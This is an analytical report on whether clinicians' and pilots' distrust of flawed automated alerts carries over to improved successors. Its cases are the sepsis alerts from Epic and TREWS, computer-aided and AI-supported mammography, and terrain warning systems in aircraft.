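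*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points for patients whom the system also marked as high risk, and notes that several of the study's authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health.

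The study compares alerts that clinicians confirmed promptly with alerts that they did not, all at hospitals with TREWS, so it comes close to measuring the harm of ignoring a correct alert. If the whole difference were due to the response, ignoring 30 correct alerts would lead to about one extra death. But nobody randomized the responses. A slow response may mean that the ward was overwhelmed or that the patient's symptoms were confusing, and either could itself raise the risk of death. The size of the difference is also a reason for caution. At 4% for each hour of delay, the figure Epic cites, an 18.7% reduction corresponds to treating patients almost five hours sooner. Some of the difference probably reflects differences between the patients or their care.

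Mirugwe (2026) attributes much of the success of TREWS to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, but adds that TREWS and the Epic model differ in too many ways for a single explanation.

The US Food and Drug Administration cleared a version of TREWS in a letter dated April 30, 2026, and Bayesian Health (2026) announced the decision on May 12. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains that this kind of clearance means the agency considers a device substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The summary FDA (2026) published with the letter is less favorable than the announcement. In 7,732 hospital encounters, the device flagged 185 of 233 sepsis cases, or 79.4%. The company had aimed to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was above 80%, but did not. The agency cleared the device based on the results as a whole.

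When each hospitalization was counted once, as it was for the first Epic model at Michigan, the TREWS device's PPV was about 19%, in a population where only 3% had sepsis. Of the device's 1,895 individual flags, 11.7% were correct, which is almost the same as the Epic model's PPV but not comparable with it. A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so some of the correct flags may have come too late to help. In September Bayesian Health announced that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, had approved an additional payment for the device. The payment gives hospitals a financial reason to adopt the device but is not new evidence that it works.

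NIHR's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports that after hospitals in Northwest London introduced an alert, flagged patients had a 14% lower relative risk of dying in the hospital and were 35% more likely to receive intravenous antibiotics within an hour. Hospitals often introduce such alerts together with staff training and new treatment plans, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the software.

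*Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* (Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues, 2024), from the same research program, reports interviews with 22 nurses and senior doctors at three trusts, the organizations that run public hospitals in England. Staff treated the alert as "a piece of the puzzle" and checked it against the patient's observations and history. Two of the trusts used the same record software. Staff at one complained of too many alerts. The other had cut back its pop-ups and held weekly meetings about sepsis and how the alert should work, and its staff used the alert more readily.

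### Whether distrust carried over

The clearest report of distrust spreading from one tool to another comes from outside sepsis care. Gold, Bunce and colleagues (2017), in *Cardiovascular care guideline implementation in community health centers in Oregon*, studied new alerts that recommended heart-protecting drugs for patients with diabetes. Clinic staff told them that earlier inaccurate, unrelated alerts had left an ingrained mistrust of all alerts. One nurse said, "It's not about the tool, it's about the culture history."

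Clinicians issued a recommended prescription within two days for only 13% to 16% of the visits where an alert appeared. Mistrust does not fully explain this low rate, because doctors also hesitated to give the drugs to women who might become pregnant or to patients already taking many pills, and the new alerts made mistakes when records were out of date. Some staff lost their mistrust over time and came to rely more on the new alerts, either because alerts in general had improved or because they were satisfied that someone had tested these properly.

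*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, published January 2026) reports a March 2022 survey of doctors in training at Penn State's hospital. The survey asked about a rule-based alert in software from Cerner, an Epic competitor, so it does not measure trust in Epic's model. Of the 80 respondents who knew the alert, 62 (77.5%) found it unhelpful. Most of those 62 said that it flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis or were already being treated for it. Yet 54% of all respondents agreed that a well-designed sepsis tool could improve care. This suggests that a bad experience with one alert need not turn doctors against all of them, although agreeing with a survey statement does not show that they would act on a new alert. Only 14% of the trainees replied, and those with strong opinions may have been more likely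 to do so.

The Penn State alert and the alert at the English trust that had cut back its pop-ups were both based on the St. John sepsis algorithm. The English staff whom Lazzarino and colleagues interviewed liked their alert much more than the Penn State staff liked theirs. The English interviewees included no junior doctors, so the two groups are hard to compare, but the algorithm alone seems unlikely to explain how staff feel about an alert.

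Two hospitals provide evidence that a new tool can overcome the reputation of an old one. Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at a hospital that had replaced a rule-based sepsis alert with TREWS. Clinicians had found the old alert inaccurate and repetitive. One doctor called it "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test even after the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis. All 20 preferred TREWS, though few understood how it worked. The clinicians had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it, reading about its validation and questioning its developers. The old alert's flaws may even have helped by making TREWS look good in comparison.

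These 20 people used TREWS daily, so the interviews would have missed anyone who had given up on sepsis alerts. Several of the researchers also had a stake in the system, and Bayesian Health itself was one of the institutions behind the study. The high response rate at all five hospitals makes it unlikely that many clinicians had given up, but the hospital had kept no records of responses to the old alert for comparison.

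The other hospital was Intermountain Medical Center in Utah, which introduced a new alert in its emergency department in 2009. An earlier rule-based alert had failed there because its developers overestimated how well it would perform, and a screening process for triage nurses had then produced so many false positives that clinicians lost interest. According to *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* (Brown, Jones and colleagues, 2016), the hospital asked clinicians what they would tolerate from the new alert, and they wanted at least 80% of sepsis cases flagged with fewer than 15 false alerts a day. Clinicians also reviewed individual cases before the launch. In use, the alert caught 76% of cases and produced about ten false alerts a day.

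Its PPV was only 5.8%, because severe sepsis occurred in fewer than 4 of every 1,000 visits. Clinicians seem to have accepted it anyway, perhaps because in a busy department they notice the number of daily interruptions more than the percentage that are false alarms.

The Utah team also found that clinicians tended to reject alerts based only on vital signs. It therefore postponed the alert from 60 to 90 minutes after arrival so that more patients would have a white blood cell count. Accuracy barely improved. Brown and colleagues write that trust improved substantially, but they did not measure it. To make alerts easier for staff to believe, the developers of TREWS also held them back until there were signs of organ dysfunction that a doctor could verify. If treatment waited for the alert, the half-hour delay in Utah would have raised a patient's risk of dying by about 2%, again at 4% an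 hour. That added risk is worth accepting if nobody would respond to an earlier alert, but not if staff would have responded anyway.

None of these studies compares clinicians who used the first Epic model with clinicians who have used only the second. The four systems in the 2026 validation would be a good place to do this, because when they switched versions they changed nothing about the alerts except the model that triggered them. If distrust carried over, staff hired before the switch should respond to fewer alerts than colleagues hired afterward on the same wards. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how many of version 2's alerts go unanswered because of distrust caused by version 1.

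### Silent running

A hospital can test a sepsis model that its staff distrust without asking them to rely on it. In silent running, the model scores patients as they are treated, and the software stores the scores without showing them to anyone. The hospital later checks which patients developed sepsis and works out how many of them the model would have flagged, how many alerts would have been false, and how many would have come before clinicians acted.

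Silent running gives a hospital far more evidence than a skeptical user can get by checking a few alerts. In 11 weeks at Tufts, the silently running model flagged about 4,500 hospitalizations, enough to estimate the PPV to within about one percentage point. The results also come from the hospital's own patients, and one emergency doctor interviewed by Henry and colleagues wanted to know about such local results before trusting a tool. And since nobody sees the alerts, they can't lead clinicians to order the cultures and antibiotics that would make the alerts look correct.

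The test has to match the way the hospital intends to use the tool. A silent run of the untuned model provides little evidence about a tuned one, and a count by patient would have hidden the effect of muting at Tufts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently side by side, but the four systems depended on live alerts for patient care and could not switch them off. The researchers instead ran the old version silently behind the new one. A hospital with a distrusted version 1 could do the reverse and run version 2 silently until it had enough cases to decide.

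A silent run delays the benefits of a good model. During the one at Tufts, the model correctly flagged about 650 patients, typically two hours before sepsis began, but no clinician saw the alerts. If each alert had brought treatment forward by an hour, they would have prevented two or three deaths on the assumptions used above, and fewer if staff already suspected sepsis in some of the patients. This is a reason to limit silent runs to weeks or months and to decide in advance what result would justify turning the alerts on.

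A silent run also can't show whether staff will respond to the alerts or whether patients will benefit. To find out, some clinicians have to see the alerts, as in MetroHealth's randomized trial, which followed its silent test of the first version.

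## Computer-aided mammography, from a failed tool to a tested successor

Breast cancer screening also had a tool that disappointed its users and gave way to a better one, and its history is longer than that of sepsis care. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). This computer-aided detection (CAD) spread to most American screening even as large studies found that it did not help radiologists find more cancers. Its successor uses deep learning and has done well in a randomized trial of more than 100,000 women, which is much stronger evidence than there is for the second Epic sepsis model.

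### How the old software worked and why it spread

Computer-aided detection (CAD) gave radiologists a second chance to find cancers they might have missed. The software searched the image for features its developers had specified, such as clusters of tiny calcium deposits, and marked each spot that resembled them. It placed up to four marks on an average mammogram. Radiologists usually read the mammogram unaided first, then turned on the marks and decided whether any marked spot needed further tests.

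Almost all the marks were false, because only about 5 in 1,000 screening mammograms come from women with cancer. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) considered the most optimistic view of CAD, that it raises sensitivity by 20%. The software would then find about one extra cancer for every 1,000 women screened, and the radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. At five seconds per mark, this would take roughly three to six hours for each extra cancer, which many hospitals would accept. False marks do harm when radiologists act on them and call healthy women back for tests.

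Fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms involved computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2001. Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. According to Lehman and colleagues, Medicare paid about $7 per exam and many private insurers paid over $20, for a national cost of more than $400 million a year. Dartmouth's *Radiologists increasingly use computer-aided detection for mammography interpretation* notes that a second reading by another radiologist brought no extra payment. Clinics that wanted a second opinion therefore had a financial reason to use software instead of asking a colleague.

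### The studies that damaged its standing

In 2007, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a large study of CAD in everyday practice. Joshua Fenton and his colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms performed at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD during that time, so the team could compare results from before and after the change.

After those seven adopted it, the share of mammograms that led to a recall for more tests rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The rate of cancers found hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, so the rise could be due to chance. The researchers estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each extra cancer found. The extra cancer might be ductal carcinoma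 in situ, abnormal cells confined to a milk duct, which are much less dangerous than invasive cancer.

The facilities had chosen whether to adopt CAD, and those that adopted it were using an early version, mostly on film. Other research was more favorable. Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study in which CAD increased sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. A European randomized trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, concluded that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to two radiologists without it. American clinics faced a different question, since most of them already had only one radiologist read each mammogram.

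Lehman and colleagues addressed the complaint about film and early versions of the software by studying 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whose mammograms the radiologist reads as normal, was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result.

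The extra false alarms seem to have declined over time. Specificity fell by 3 percentage points in the 2007 study, but by only half a point, from 91.9% to 91.4%, in a follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms through 2006 that NEJM Clinician summarizes. Lehman and colleagues found no drop. Better software and digital images may have helped. Radiologists may also have learned to ignore the marks, which would have removed the software's main harm along with most of its benefit.

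### Radiologists who ran the software and dismissed its marks

Radiologists' use of CAD is a poor measure of their confidence in it. In a survey of 257 radiologists reported in Health Imaging's *Study: Radiologists more confident in double reading than CAD*, 75% used CAD at least sometimes, but only 55% believed it improved cancer detection. At least a fifth therefore used CAD without believing that it improved detection. By contrast, 75% believed that a second reading by a colleague improved detection, but only 28% used it. Payment is an obvious explanation for both gaps, though a shortage of colleagues could also explain the second.

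In a University of Chicago experiment, eight radiologists read 300 cases, including 69 cancers, and then reconsidered them with CAD. They dismissed 70% of the correct marks because they mistook the cancers for something benign, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists prove hasty in dismissing breast CAD*. *Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, 2012) found that radiologists made fewer errors with CAD but likewise ignored more than two thirds of its prompts. In a 2014 study reported in Fierce Healthcare's *CAD has little effect on radiologists' diagnoses*, radiologists rarely changed their minds after seeing the marks.

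Statistics on use cannot detect this kind of disuse, because the software was running and the clinic was billing for it. The radiologists were only partly at fault, since a correct mark looks the same as the thousands of false ones. Unlike a nurse who dismisses a sepsis alert unread, the Chicago radiologists looked at the marked spot and judged it harmless, so checking did not protect them from a mistake. The experiment cannot show whether they distrusted CAD or were simply confident in their first reading. Stamatia Destounis, a breast imaging specialist, favored the second explanation in *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. She thought that novices believed the marks, while experts had made up their minds before turning them on.

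Clinics had reasons besides payment to keep the software. AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* mentions that it reassured radiologists and might help as a defense in malpractice suits. In the same article, Fenton says that a 2001 vote in Congress to require payment had made the technology harder to question. Medicare stopped paying for CAD in 2018 (Medical Xpress, 2022), eleven years after the first of the two damaging studies.

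### Cancers that the software left unmarked

The best support for the protective view comes from 107 radiologists in the Lehman study who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. If CAD caused the whole difference, it led these radiologists to miss roughly 100 more cancers in the 337,572 mammograms they read with it. Lehman suggested in AJMC, a managed care journal, that radiologists may have depended on the software and overlooked suspicious spots it did not mark.

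Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD on the harder cases. But they also cite an experiment by Taplin and colleagues that is consistent with it. In that experiment, radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked, at least when the lesion contained no calcium deposits.

The same radiologist can make both kinds of error. A radiologist may dismiss nearly every mark as a false alarm but still feel reassured when there is no mark, and so lose the help CAD could give while still making the omission errors it encourages. Distrust protects such a radiologist only if it extends to the absence of marks. One way to ensure this is to read the image thoroughly before turning on the marks.

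### How the newer software differs

Deep-learning software learns what cancer looks like from large numbers of mammograms, instead of searching for features that developers have listed. It can also rate the whole exam. Transpara, the product used in the Swedish trial, scores each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. A clinic can use that score to decide how many radiologists should read the mammogram, which it could not do with the old software's scattered marks.

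The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to a control group or an AI group between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as was usual there. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. These radiologists could see the score and, for scores of 8 or more, marks on suspicious spots.

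Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines results from both papers.

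| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The old software had mostly added recalls, and the only extra cancers it found in the Lehman study were carcinomas in situ. Of the 76 extra cancers in MASAI, 53 were invasive, mostly small ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

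Interval cancers are the better test of whether the extra detections matter, because they surfaced despite screening. The AI group had 12% fewer per woman, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial's goal was only to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It narrowly met that goal, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48).

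AI-supported screening therefore found 76 more cancers but prevented at most about 11 from appearing in the next two years. Most of the other 65 would presumably have been found later, and some might never have caused symptoms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, considers a real benefit more likely than overdiagnosis because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. A drop in cancers at the next screening round would be stronger evidence of a benefit. The radiologists also knew which mammograms belonged to the AI group and may have read them more carefully as a result.

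### Later trials and current use

In early 2026 MASAI was still the only randomized trial of AI-supported screening with published results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Results from non-randomized studies also favored AI. The European panel cites two in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. AuntMinnie reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI did about as well as two radiologists.

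*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial that used AI for a different purpose. ScreenTrustMRI enrolled women whose mammograms looked normal but whom AI rated as high risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. Much of that benefit must come from the MRI itself, but the result suggests that AI can identify women for whom the scan is worthwhile.

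A much larger British trial, EDITH, is to include 700,000 women at 30 sites and test whether software can replace the second human reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *Real potential but not a quick fix* but warned that AI would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening, as have other parts of Europe, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines its use in Germany's national program. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told the university that starting to use AI was fairly easy because a clinic mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems.

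### Whether memories of CAD slowed adoption

There is little evidence that memories of the old software have slowed adoption of the new. Most of it is warnings from experts, which show that they still remember the old software but not that those memories have kept clinics from using AI. The best-known warning is a 2022 editorial by Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, two breast screening researchers. UCLA Health quotes their complaint that medicine was "failing to learn from our past mistakes in mammography." They wanted Medicare to pay for AI only if it improved patients' outcomes.

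If anything, the editorial is evidence against the claim. Elmore and Lee were worried because clinics were adopting AI quickly, much as they had adopted CAD. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* reports that radiologists felt pressure to use and promote AI. If bad memories of CAD had been slowing adoption, the warning would have been less necessary.

Better evidence would come from asking radiologists who had used CAD why they had or had not adopted AI, and comparing their answers with those of younger colleagues who never used CAD. Comparing countries would not settle the matter, because slower adoption in the United States than in Sweden could reflect memories of CAD or, more simply, a difference in how clinics read mammograms. AI saves the most work where two radiologists read every mammogram, because it can replace many of the second readings. American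 clinics typically use one reader, and even ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, says in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* that the savings there would be smaller.

Money and law also affect whether clinics adopt AI. CAD spread when insurers paid for it, so an American clinic that has to cover the cost of AI itself has a reason to wait, regardless of its experience with CAD. Liability could encourage or discourage adoption, because a low AI score might help a radiologist defend a missed cancer, while a mark the radiologist dismissed might help the patient's lawyer. Regulators have already allowed Transpara onto the market in the United States and Europe, so lack of approval does not explain delays with that product. But *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend double reading, which a screening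 program has to consider before it drops one of the readers. Until MASAI published its interval cancer results in 2026, even clinicians with no memory of CAD could reasonably have waited for them.

### How much of the distrust should carry over

By 2015, good evidence supported distrust of CAD. Whether that distrust should extend to a newer product depends on how much the two share, and the answer differs for each complaint. The complaint that the software adds recalls without finding more cancer does not apply to Transpara as MASAI used it. A radiologist who dismissed Transpara's marks because of experience with CAD would make the same mistake that some nurses may make with the second Epic model.

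The complaint that software makes radiologists less attentive is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the radiologists as much as the software. Elmore, who now helps lead PRISM, an American trial of AI in mammography, warns in a comment on Topol that clinics usually show radiologists the AI's report before they look at the exam. With CAD, they could form their own opinion first. Seeing the report beforehand makes it easier for a wrong score to sway them. MASAI's results were good despite any such harm among its radiologists, but radiologists who have used an accurate tool for years may become less careful than those in a trial.

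Clinics can guard against this without asking anyone to distrust the software. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD could not see the AI's results while reading. An exam that the AI rated as risky went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could therefore catch a cancer they had missed without influencing their first readings. This arrangement gives up the workload savings of using one reader.

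Evidence for one version of the new software also has to hold for the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version was better at recognizing cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but not interval cancers, which they had missed. It gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, and to 44.5% of the interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version.

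Topol, in *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*, argues that the evidence now justifies using AI on every mammogram. MASAI is a good reason to agree for programs like Sweden's, with two readers and a similar product. It is weaker evidence for an American clinic with one reader, because the trial did not compare one radiologist using AI with the same radiologist working alone. CAD failed that comparison, so a clinic that remembers CAD has good reason to ask for the same comparison before paying for the new software.

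## Terrain warnings in aircraft

A pilot who hears a terrain warning may have only seconds to act. Airliners have carried terrain warning systems since the mid-1970s. The early systems gave so many false alarms that crews distrusted them, and a much better version followed in 1996.

Terrain warnings are meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). Business Aviation Insider's *NBAA Safety Committee Works to Reduce Controlled Flight Into Terrain Accidents* describes this as a crew unintentionally flying an airworthy aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle, often unaware that a collision is imminent. For example, the crew may have mistaken one valley for another or set the altimeter wrongly. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, such accidents caused most deaths in commercial aviation between 1988 and 1995.

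### The first system and its false alarms

US airlines began installing the ground proximity warning system (GPWS) after a TWA crash near Washington's Dulles airport in 1974. The system measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below it. It sounded an alarm if, for example, the aircraft was descending too fast, the ground beneath it was rising too quickly, or the aircraft was low with its landing gear still up.

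AINonline (2006) explains two weaknesses of this design. The system could not sense the ground ahead, so a steep mountainside set off the alarm only when it was too late to climb over it. Because a normal landing brings an aircraft close to the ground, the system also had to switch off part of its logic for landing, so it could not warn a crew about to touch down short of the runway.

The early system looked only downward, which also caused unwanted alarms. Quickly rising ground could set off the alarm even when an aircraft was passing safely over a hill, and so could a faulty height reading. *Guidance for Operators on Training Programme*, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, distinguishes false alerts from nuisance alerts. A false alert is one that the aircraft's position could not justify, probably because of a fault. A nuisance alert is appropriate but unneeded, because the crew can tell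 by independent means that the flight path is safe. *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019), from the airlines' trade association, IATA, says that both kinds plagued the early system and led pilots to distrust it when the danger was real.

The ground proximity warning system (GPWS) saved lives despite its false alarms. *The performance of warning systems in avoiding controlled-flight-into-terrain (CFIT) accidents* (1982) reviewed American accident data and pilots' incident reports, and concluded that GPWS and a similar alarm for air traffic controllers had dramatically reduced accidents. False and nuisance alarms continued, but the review found no evidence that they had caused an accident. It attributed the systems' success partly to the persistence of the alarms, which suggests that a persistent alarm can get a response even from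 a skeptical crew. In a study for NASA, Porter and Loomis (1981) found about 18 serious incidents in which one of the two alarms was the first thing to prompt a recovery. In six of them, it was apparently the only warning.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, also judged GPWS effective in its *Safety Recommendation* (1992). A Dutch study published in Flight Safety Digest (1996) found that 75% of the aircraft in 156 such accidents had no GPWS. This suggests that GPWS helped, but the evidence would be stronger if the study had also given the share of all commercial aircraft without it. The alarm was often wrong, as pilots of the 1970s believed, but ignoring it would still have been a mistake.

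### What the 1996 version added

Honeywell's enhanced system, EGPWS, compares the aircraft's position, ideally from GPS, with a stored map of the world's terrain, obstacles and runways. It continuously calculates two zones ahead of the aircraft and issues a caution for terrain in one and a warning to pull up for terrain in the other. It also uses a minimum safe height around each runway to warn a crew that is landing short. The general name for such equipment is a terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), and about 95% of airlines use Honeywell's.

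Flight Safety Foundation cites an Airbus analysis in which the rate of controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accidents fell by a factor of seven between 1997 and 2017, though better navigation displays contributed to the fall along with terrain awareness and warning systems (TAWS). In a report on the risks to large commercial aircraft, the UK Civil Aviation Authority (2011) knew of only one fatal CFIT accident to an aircraft with a working TAWS, and the crew had ignored the warning.

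### How pilots responded

The best small dataset on how crews respond to terrain warnings comes from the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Avoidance of Controlled Flight Into Terrain (CFIT)* (2007), which examined flight recordings from 37% of British airline flights between April 2005 and March 2006. The recordings contained 54 hard warnings, which tell a crew to pull up. The authority judged 12 of these genuine, and in all 12 the crew reacted well within the expected time.

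The same notice says that false and nuisance warnings were about seven times as frequent as genuine ones. Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* repeated that ratio next to the figures of 54 and 12, which give 42 unwanted warnings to 12 genuine ones, or 3.5 to 1. Those figures come from the flight recordings alone, while the authority's higher ratio also covers the incident reports that British crews must file. The incident reports must therefore have contained an even larger share of unwanted warnings. The PPV was 22% in the recordings and about 12.5% overall. The recordings are the better guide to what happens in the cockpit, since the authority found signs that crews underreported and misreported warnings.

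The authority worried that so many unwanted warnings would slow crews' reactions, but its data showed no sign of this. The data covered only 12 genuine warnings, too few to rule out a delay. If crews reacted late to one genuine warning in ten, a sample of 12 would contain no late reactions 28% of the time.

Hard warnings were also rare. The authority estimated 26 per million flights, so a pilot who flies 500 times a year would hear one about every 77 years on average, though pilots on mountainous routes would hear more. Honeywell's estimate of up to 60 per million would shorten that interval to as little as about 33 years. Most airline pilots who distrusted the enhanced system in 2006 therefore can't have learned to distrust it from its hard warnings. They more likely learned to from cautions, colleagues or the old equipment.

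Honeywell has far more data, because its units record the flight from 20 seconds before each alert to 10 seconds after it. In *À la Mode*, Darby (2012) reports Honeywell engineer Yasuo Ishihara's analysis of records from more than 18 million flights. Pilots responded most often to warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and next most often to warnings that the landing gear was still up near the ground. They responded to "pull up" warnings and milder terrain alerts at similar rates, though Ishihara had expected a much higher rate for "pull up" warnings. When pilots responded, they most often took about two seconds, whatever the alert.

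These records are hard to interpret. Ishihara counted a response when the nose rose by more than 1.4 degrees, and the response times leave out crews who did nothing. The units did not record the date, time or weather, so many of the alerts may have sounded in clear daylight, when airline procedures did not require a response. Crews who saw the mountain and knew they would clear it look the same in the data as crews who wrongly dismissed the warning.

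Dan Gurney, a member of a Flight Safety Foundation group on these accidents, had no doubt that pilots were too skeptical. In a 2006 letter in Aviation Safety World, *TAWS/EGPWS Misunderstandings*, he complained that pilots often kept "totally unfounded" biases about nuisance warnings. Honeywell had counted over 30 aircraft saved by the system, and Gurney thought the true number was probably over 100. He said that many of the companies and departments that analyze flight recordings dismissed warnings as faults without justification. If he was right, some of the 42 warnings that the British authority classed as unwanted may also have been genuine. But "totally unfounded" is an overstatement, because Honeywell's own records contain many alerts that had nothing to do with danger.

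### Outdated databases

IATA published Honeywell's breakdown of what had set off the alerts that depend on the stored map.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| The runway was missing from the database | 44% |
| The aircraft's navigation computer had the wrong position | 13% |
| The crew was flying close to terrain in clear conditions | 12% |
| The altimeter was set to read zero at the runway, with no GPS-based height to correct it | 9% |
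| The terrain data were too coarse | 7% |
| The aircraft was descending too early or flying toward terrain or an obstacle | 2% |
| Other causes | 13% |

Only about one alert in 50 came from the danger the system is designed to detect. This share is much lower than the British figures, partly because it counts cautions as well as hard warnings. The alerts were still worth answering, because an unneeded climb uses some fuel and takes a few minutes, while missing a genuine alert can kill everyone on board. Answering would be worthwhile even if far fewer than 2% of alerts were genuine.

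Don Bateman, the Honeywell engineer who created the enhanced system, argued that most of the problem was fixable. He told FlightGlobal that database errors typically caused about two thirds of unwanted warnings, and that Honeywell sent out free corrected databases three times a year. He wrote in *Indispensable Upgrades* (2008) that many airlines had never updated their databases. More than half of the 18,000 large jets with the system also lacked a direct GPS feed. With current software, a current database and GPS, he said, aircraft had fewer than one unwanted alert per 20,000 flights.

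Honeywell's records support Bateman, although he had an interest in blaming the airlines rather than the product. Runways were usually missing from the database because the airline had not installed the latest version, and 98% of alerts about ground rising too fast came from aircraft that had older software, lacked GPS or lacked the GPS-based height calculation.

Pilots were therefore partly right to be wary. A pilot whose airline never updated its database was right to expect many unwanted alerts, even though the manufacturer had already fixed their main cause. The same was true of nurses at hospitals that kept the first Epic sepsis model after its replacement came out. In both cases someone else decided whether to install the improvement, so users could not fix the problem by trusting the system more.

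Outdated equipment can also fail to sound an alarm. Bateman describes an aircraft that hit power lines about 1,200 meters short of a runway in 2006. Its enhanced system gave no warning because it had old software and no direct GPS feed. With newer software and a direct feed, he says, the crew would have had more than 30 seconds' notice. FlightGlobal appears to describe the same event, involving a Mexicana Airbus A319 approaching Zacatecas in Mexico. Pilots who distrust alarms but are reassured by silence would have no protection against this kind of failure.

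### The 2015 sightseeing crash in Alaska

On June 25, 2015, a single-engine floatplane operated by Promech Air hit a mountain near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing the pilot and all eight passengers. The plane had a terrain warning system, but someone had switched off the alerts. The accident report, NTSB (2017), contains evidence about why.

The passengers were due back on their cruise ship by 12:30, and the flight left Rudyerd Bay at 12:07. The pilot took the shorter route over land, which takes about 25 minutes, in low cloud and rain. Pilots on that route normally flew past two similar-looking mountains before turning west. He turned after the first, probably because he mistook it for the second, and flew almost straight and level toward the second mountain for about 30 seconds. Two seconds before impact he pulled up hard, which suggests he had only just seen it. The airplane hit the mountain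 at about 1,600 feet, some 300 feet below the top.

The airplane's system met a federal standard that requires alerts in cruising flight when the aircraft is less than 700 feet above the ground. But federal rules allowed this floatplane to cruise as low as 500 feet, so a pilot could fly legally and still hear alerts constantly. Promech's pilots told investigators that frequent nuisance alerts during tours and water landings sometimes led them to use a switch that turned off both the spoken alerts and the text warnings on the screen.

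Several facts suggest that an unsuitable threshold, rather than lasting distrust, explains this. The equipment was still producing nuisance alerts in 2015, and a newer terrain database would not have changed the threshold, so the pilots had not overlooked an improvement. They also had not rejected the equipment as a whole. Several called it very capable and used its map and computer-drawn view of the terrain to judge distances, and the company's president called it a primary tool for avoiding terrain. An earlier survey had found that operators in southeast Alaska expected terrain awareness to be the most important safety benefit of installing such equipment.

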